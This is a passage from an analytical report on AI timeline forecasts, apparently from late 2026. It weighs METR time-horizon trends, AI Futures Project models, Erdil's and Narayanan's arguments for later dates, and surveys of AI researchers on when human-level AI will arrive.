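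A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could solve them side by side.

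### From seven months to four

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time of the time horizon at seven months for models released since 2019, and suggested it might have shortened to four months in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a more gradual change, from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

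Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

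She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took eight hours or longer. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

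In November METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

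### Extending the trend

To find out when the horizon will reach a given length, one counts the doublings still needed and multiplies by the time each one takes:

months needed = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present horizon)

A reasonable starting point is 16 hours in mid-2026, the longest horizon that METR's tasks could then measure reliably. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times as long, or almost exactly seven doublings. The horizon would reach a working year in late 2028 if each doubling takes four months (28 months in total), or in mid-2030 if each takes seven (49 months).

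The projected dates don't depend much on the starting horizon. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the true starting horizon were 7 hours instead of 16, the dates would be only five to eight months later.

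The writer Ramez Naam proposed a much bigger correction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. The table applies the larger correction to the 50% horizon, and shows what happens if human-level work requires ten years on a single task instead of one year.

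| Starting horizon in mid-2026 | Target | Doublings needed | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | One work-year | 7.0 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 7 hours | One work-year | 8.2 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 16 hours | Ten work-years | 10.3 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| 23 minutes (16 hours divided by 41) | One work-year | 12.3 | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

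Every date in the table is before 2035. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a work-year by the end of 2035 even if each doubling took 16 months, more than twice the historical average. So anyone who wants a date after 2035 from this calculation has to dispute its assumptions. Naam disputes them too, arguing that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing. If he is right, the horizon on real work is doubling more slowly than METR's horizon, and the last row of the table is too early.

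The calculation assumes, first, that the trend holds. Exponential trends in technology do end, and this one could slow if chips or electricity became scarce. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in earlier years may therefore have been easier to achieve. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which makes this less of a problem for the extrapolation. But the relationship could easily change again for tasks that take months, and nobody has much data on those.

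The trend could also speed up. A skilled person can keep a project going for decades, so an AI that fully matched people might have no finite horizon. Horizons would have to grow faster than any fixed doubling time allows to reach that point. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much acceleration to expect.

The second assumption is that a long horizon on software tasks means human-level ability, and METR rejects it. METR says that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs are messier than the tasks it tests and draw on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold gap takes 3.3 doublings to close, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. A field whose horizon is a hundredth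 of software's would lag by two to four years, which still allows a date before 2035, but only if its horizon grows as fast as software's.

### From an automated coder to human-level AI

Those who expect human-level AI soon don't have to claim that software skill is the same thing as human-level ability. They can argue that AI will first learn to do AI research, and that the automated researchers will then develop whatever abilities are missing. The AI Futures Project has turned this argument into a mathematical simulation, the AI Futures Model, which passes through three main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

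1. An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
3. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An automated coder could still fall well short of human level in other fields. TED-AI exceeds human level, so human-level AI should arrive no later than TED-AI.

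The model links these milestones through a feedback loop. AI that writes code lets a company run more experiments with the same staff. Those experiments lead to better algorithms, which have the same effect as training on more computing power. The model therefore combines algorithms and hardware into a single quantity called effective compute. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which takes over more of the work. Once AI can do the coding, the speed of progress depends heavily on its "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running.

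The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Its makers first based this on METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement from three years at 80% reliability to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change in judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

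In August the group added two other methods. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, thought the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and put the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028.

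The estimate of 2 is uncertain, partly because it draws on surveys of employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the amount above 1 has to grow 475-fold, which takes 8.9 doublings and moves the date to the spring of 2030. So if uplift keeps growing at this rate, even a very pessimistic estimate of how useful AI is today pushes back the automated coder's predicted arrival by only about two years.

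The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo said he was struck by the agreement. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the methods aren't fully independent because the same people chose the inputs to all of them. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

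### How the group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Most of its authors expected slower progress, though many readers took the scenario as the group's prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

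| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 |
| Turn of 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably in 2027 |

The rows in the table aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ (a superhuman coder is a slightly stronger version of an automated coder). But the dates clearly moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026, counting a small shift in August.

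In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the earlier dates: METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, new models kept up with it, and coding agents were becoming much more popular. Kokotajlo and colleagues also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

The group also compares the pace of actual AI progress with its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Even at that pace, the scenario would reach its conclusion long before 2035.

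Until August, the group hadn't been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. It then decided that all its forecasts would assume AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible. Chalmers's timing premise also sets aside any decision to slow AI down.

### The November forecast

The group's newest and earliest dates rest mainly on one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

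Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of research taste, which assumes that progress doesn't speed up, gave July or September 2027. An exponential projection of how much employees at AI companies say AI helps them gave mid-2028. When they ran their full model and kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

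Even the slowest of these results gives a date more than six years before the end of 2035. But the evidence behind them is thinner than the number of methods suggests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of what it saw was open to more than one interpretation. A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance could mean that the model was too cautious or that the measurement was too high. Mowshowitz complained instead that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

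The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepted much of the report but not the conclusion that superintelligence was coming in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might still struggle to produce AI that is superhuman at everything else, for instance because it couldn't collect enough data in other fields. People who predict later dates have usually doubted this step from AI research to other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. Tadepalli also suspected that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic having more computing power for experiments, which would make the feedback loop weaker than the group thinks.

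His objection is strong against 2027 but much weaker against a date before 2035. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2028, the step to human-level ability in other fields could take seven years and still finish in 2035. During those years, very large numbers of AI systems would help collect data and design experiments. Human-level AI would arrive after 2035 only if, even with all that effort, the missing abilities took longer to develop than the time from GPT-3 to the end of 2026, or if the superhuman researcher arrived much later than the group expects.

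In August the model gave an automated coder a nearly 90% chance of arriving by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's own forecasters, thought this was too confident, partly because the model leaves out unknown obstacles, and lowered his own figure to 80%.

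## The case that 2035 is too early

The people who argue in most detail that 2035 is too early still expect human-level AI within decades, and in 2026 some of them moved their dates earlier. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who now works at Google DeepMind, has made the fullest case. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045, about 20 years away, and gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. By November 2026, 19 months later, his median was 2040, about 13 years away, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

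Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that discussion, used to hold a position between the two camps. He began arguing in 2025 that AI was much less useful than it looked because it couldn't learn on the job, but his median estimate for when it would be able to was 2032. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030.

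Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give no date but expect the largest effects of AI to take decades.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Earlier view | Latest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AI does all remote work | 2045 (April 2025) | 2040, for "full automation" (November 2026) |
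| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 (early 2026) | AGI could easily be more than a decade away (July 2026) |
| Patel | AI that learns on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work | 2032 (2025) | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects on the economy and society | Decades (April 2025) | Narayanan's view unchanged (September 2026) |

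Erdil's new date may be for a harder event than his old one, since "full automation" could include physical work. Both of Ord's statements predate the autumn's results in mathematics. Forecasters outside these four rows also moved their dates earlier. Every forecaster tracked in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

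### Erdil's argument from revenue and computing power

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil used revenue as a proxy. He reasoned that AI able to do all this work would generate roughly as much revenue as employers now pay people to do it. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, but Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, by about 2033.

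Erdil expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In the forecast he found most plausible, the growth rate of AI revenue falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

So far revenue has grown much faster than that. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. 80,000 Hours puts the growth in that revenue over the previous six months at an annualised 700%, or a doubling every four months. At that rate, revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2029. With Erdil's 30% slowdown at each doubling, it would get there in the late 2030s, and with half that slowdown, in about 2031. So this argument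 supports a date after 2035 only if growth slows about as sharply as Erdil guessed.

Erdil's other calculation concerns computing power. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a report online. He attributes these differences to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills evolution has refined most in people are the hardest to build into machines. If the pattern continues, the first AI workers able to do everything will need at least as much computing power as the brains they replace. If each brain performs 10^15 operations a second, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24 operations a second. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy a little over ten times that.

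At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips supplied about a two-thousandth of the computing power of all brains combined. If the chips' total power doubled every year, it would match that of the brains at the end of 2035. If it tripled every year, 80,000 Hours' figure for the recent growth of the world's computing power, it would do so in late 2031, although growth may slow before then.

A bigger problem is that this is the computing power needed to replace all remote workers. By Erdil's estimate of the brain's computing power, one NVIDIA H100 chip already matches one person. The first human-level AI could exist years before anyone could run enough copies to do all the world's remote work. That makes 2040 a late estimate for human-level AI, even if Erdil is right about full automation.

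AI also shows little sign yet of losing its cost advantage. 80,000 Hours describes an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which found that AI's cost stayed at around 3% of a person's as the tasks it could complete got longer. That analysis used METR's software tasks, though, and software is where AI is strongest. Erdil also pointed out that in 2025 AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 or equivalent, roughly what the average person in the world produces. But the rent on an H100 rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though better chips are available, presumably because customers are getting more out of each H100.

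Erdil disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo mainly over whether AI could speed up AI research enormously without many more chips. Erdil doubts it could, because he thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, and experiments need computing power and data as well as ideas. Many of the best software improvements also seem to work only in very large training runs. A researcher's anecdote in 80,000 Hours' review supports his view: some work that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon, yet progress over that decade continued at the same pace.

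In 2025 Erdil put the chance of a tenfold acceleration of this kind within a decade at about 10%. He now puts the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research is some evidence against Erdil's view, because it suggests that AI can do much of a researcher's job before it can do most other jobs. The estimate doesn't test his point about bottlenecks, since nobody held Anthropic's computing power fixed while AI took over more of the work.

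### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. They separate the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the development of products that use them. People and companies must then adopt those products, and adoption has to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. They present slow change as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

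Most of this is about the effects of AI, so it is compatible with human-level AI by 2035. A laboratory could build such a system in 2034, and hospitals could still be working out how to use it in 2050. The argument also doesn't depend much on how good the latest model is. When GPT-5's disappointing reception persuaded some readers of the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they possibly didn't quite understand it. By the same reasoning, the impressive models of 2026 don't refute the thesis.

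Narayanan also predicted that even if AI automated every task in most cognitive jobs, there would be no sudden break. He was commenting in September 2026 on Anthropic's report that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. He expected that people would still do the work that falls between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He cited software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster.

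Narayanan's prediction is a reason to expect human-level AI later if people keep doing the work between tasks because AI does it badly, since AI would then still be below human level. But companies might keep people in that work because they want a person in charge, in which case human-level AI could already exist. Narayanan gives some support to both explanations. He thinks this work is hard to formalise, and he also welcomes the human bottleneck as a way to stay in control.

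Narayanan also doubts that more productive researchers will mean faster research. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and he thinks AI makes this worse because people who use the same models end up with similar ideas. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the normal-technology framework as correct and useful unless a discontinuity occurs. The obvious candidate for a discontinuity is AI that improves itself, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

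### Learning on the job, reliability and novelty

Many researchers have doubted that existing methods could reach human level. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The result is evidence that current approaches are missing something, but it isn't evidence of how long that will take to find. The question didn't mention a date or ask whether AGI was possible, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new approach to succeed by 2030.

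Patel's candidate was the ability to learn on the job. A language model does most of its learning in training, from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and its internal settings are then normally fixed. It can use notes and examples that fit into its working memory, but six months of corrections don't give it the skill a person would gain from them. This could be slow to fix, because current training needs many examples where a person needs a few, and changing a model's settings to teach it one thing can damage what it already knows.

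Patel still holds this view. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. He changed his date because, like the AI Futures Project, he now expects AI to automate AI research. He thinks this would produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. By this reasoning, the missing ability would delay human-level AI for long only if AI couldn't do AI research without it.

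Reliability is a problem because errors accumulate. If a project has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the project has a 37% chance of success, unless someone catches the mistakes. A project of 1,000 steps needs an error rate ten times lower to have the same chance. In 2025 some people thought this would require AI a hundred times more reliable, and Andrej Karpathy said that October that it would take another decade to make agents work.

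Two months later he was marvelling at coding agents. According to 80,000 Hours, the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, without visible progress on continual learning or the other supposed prerequisites. Developers had used more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step. Long projects had looked hopeless for AI because errors compound over many steps. For the same reason, cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

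Karpathy's reversal badly weakens the argument that reliable agents need a breakthrough, and it should make people more cautious about calling any other ability a prerequisite. But it was about programming, where an agent can run its code and check whether it works, so it doesn't show that agents will become reliable at every kind of work.

How well AI copes with novelty is harder to judge. Driving is a common example, because unusual situations keep turning up on the road. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that driverless cars were still few and that people in remote centres were helping them more than one might expect. The companies also restrict where the cars can go. They can still automate a lot of useful driving, but human drivers don't need their roads chosen in advance.

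Even Erdil expects AI to improve quickly at some kinds of unfamiliar tasks. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop that sells many thousands of them. If that happens and his median stays at 2040, he must think that the ability to learn unfamiliar games falls far short of the ability to learn unfamiliar jobs.

### Training on answers that a program can check

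Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a problem, such as fixing a bug. A program checks each attempt, for instance by running tests on the code, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. This works best when checking is quick and cheap and the model can start again thousands of times.

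Nobody can train a chief executive that way, because the results of a business strategy take months or years to appear, and a company can't rerun the same year with a different strategy. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether the strategy was right. Checkable problems also come with a goal that someone else has chosen, so they give a model little practice at deciding what is worth doing. METR and others have observed that the amount of feedback in a field seems to be the best predictor of how fast AI improves there.

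Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it gave slightly less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. On that view, AI may be able to do years' worth of easily checked work and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job.

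Patel answers that improvements in AI tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many fields. When a critic objected that finding the right thing to measure is most of the work, Patel suggested measures such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

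The transformer is a weak example, because it spread as a method rather than a skill and needed fresh training for each new use. The reasoning models are better evidence, but 80,000 Hours found no public measurement of how much training on checkable problems improves other work. The companies may have their own measurements. If the effect is small, AI could be superhuman at coding for years and still be mediocre at running a small business. This possibility is one of the strongest remaining arguments for a date after 2035, and AI's success at mathematics does little to weaken it, because proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check.

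### Original insight and the mathematical results of 2026

The mathematical results are stronger evidence against the claim that AI can't produce original ideas. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Bauschard (2026), *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, collects this and several other results.

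Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. After that, nobody can plausibly say that AI only repeats what people have already worked out. But AI may still make discoveries mostly by combining known ideas with enormous persistence. OpenAI's model did this in May when it disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart. It worked through the possible approaches until one succeeded, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Few mathematicians had tried to disprove the conjecture, because most believed it, and one who had begun the same approach gave up when it became too complicated. However, people also solve most of their problems by patiently applying familiar tools.

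Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* argued in August that finding the right question can be at least as hard as answering it. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the interesting ones by trying them all. A yes-or-no question already contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. Since no program can check whether a question is good, reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't directly teach the skill of finding good questions.

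Ord ranks the invention of new fields even higher. He writes that someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but it took two thousand years for anyone to think of them.

The autumn's results don't refute this argument, because people had posed the most famous problems that AI solved, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Ord didn't claim that AI can't ask good questions. He thought there was very little evidence either way, and that the ability might arrive very swiftly. Narayanan's own tests found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement when they did open-ended research, but he doesn't base his case on this because they might soon overcome these weaknesses.

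Patel accepts that the gap exists but thinks it matters much less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. His example is the transformer, which was introduced in a 2017 paper. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knew all the published research might quickly find the next useful combination of known ideas.

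This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because in 2015 nobody knew which combination to look for, and testing a new architecture properly takes a lot of computing power. An AI researcher with poor judgement about which ideas to try would use up its computing power on bad ones and run into the bottleneck that Erdil expects.

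## How the date changes with the definition of human level

Some of these forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project gives 2027 for AI that can take over the research at an AI company, and Erdil gives 2040 for full automation, so both could be right.

The table below lists eight definitions of human-level AI, roughly from least to most demanding. Two of its sources are large group forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events.

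| What AI must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Match an average person overall (Chalmers's "AI") | Between 2040 and 2100, as of 2010 | Chalmers |
| Replace an AI company's software engineers (automated coder) | Mid-2028 and mid-2030, as of April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland |
| Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Alexander |
| Do all remote jobs | 2045, as of April 2025; 2040 for "full automation", as of November 2026 | Erdil |
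| Outperform a 90th-percentile professional at most of the work in every non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Match top experts at virtually all intellectual work | Around 2028 (35% to 65% chance before 2028), as of November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2047, as of 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
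| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116, as of 2023 | Grace and colleagues |

The dates don't always get later as the definitions get harder. AI that matched top experts at virtually all intellectual work could do almost any remote job, so it should arrive no earlier than AI that can do remote jobs. In the table, the expert-level AI arrives more than a decade earlier because the two dates come from people who disagree about how fast AI is improving.

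### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Comparing a single forecaster's dates for different definitions isolates the effect of the definition. Eli Lifland writes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026) that in April 2025 he expected top-expert AI only a year after a superhuman coder. In January 2026 his median was early 2032 for an automated coder and the start of 2035 for top-expert AI. For him, then, extending the definition from one occupation to nearly all intellectual work adds between one and three years. New evidence has moved his dates by more than that. Ten months after he gave the 2035 date, his group thought top-expert AI might well arrive before 2028.

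Different forecasters' dates can also be much further apart for a single definition. Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to Erdil's idea of automating remote work, yet their dates are about twelve years apart. Part of that gap may come from Erdil's newer date including physical work. But in 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all answered the same question, about when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that then existed. Forethought shows that their medians were very different, although each spread the probability so widely that the forecasts overlapped a lot.

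In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also think that different definitions explain some of the disagreement across the field, but not all of it. They say that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of the report for RAND, an American research organisation, and its researchers checked and revised it.

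Among people who forecast AI for a living, the choice of definition seems to change the predicted date by a few years, while differences in their views about AI progress seem to change it by a decade or more. The wording of the question has changed the date far more among AI researchers in general.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks about two versions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour applies the same test to occupations instead of tasks. For both, the survey tells respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation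 is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the average curve reaches 50%, which may not match the date a typical respondent gave. The 2016 survey's date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away.

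| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both launched between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this did not notably change the answers.

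In 2023 the average forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives a rough estimate of about 26% by 2035. Researchers from the same population who were asked about full automation of labour instead gave it a 10% chance by 2037, and so less than 10% by 2035.

Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question made a large difference. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a list of probabilities and asked for the matching years. They gave the other half a list of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the matching probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2040, and the second by 2057. Nobody knows which form produces more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The combined date of 2047 can be quoted to show that researchers expect human-level AI well after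 2035, but it would probably have been about 2040 or 2057 if all the respondents had been asked in the same form.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. However, the expected date for at least one milestone did not move earlier. In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or around 2050. The 2024 respondents' median was about 2054, according to Todd.

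The 2023 respondents thus expected AI to do every task better than people about three years before it could solve one of those problems. But a mathematician working with Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, and no machine yet does every task better than people. Any ranking of definitions, including the table above, could be wrong in the same way, because the order of difficulty for AI isn't necessarily the same as for people.

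### Why "every task" and "every occupation" got different dates

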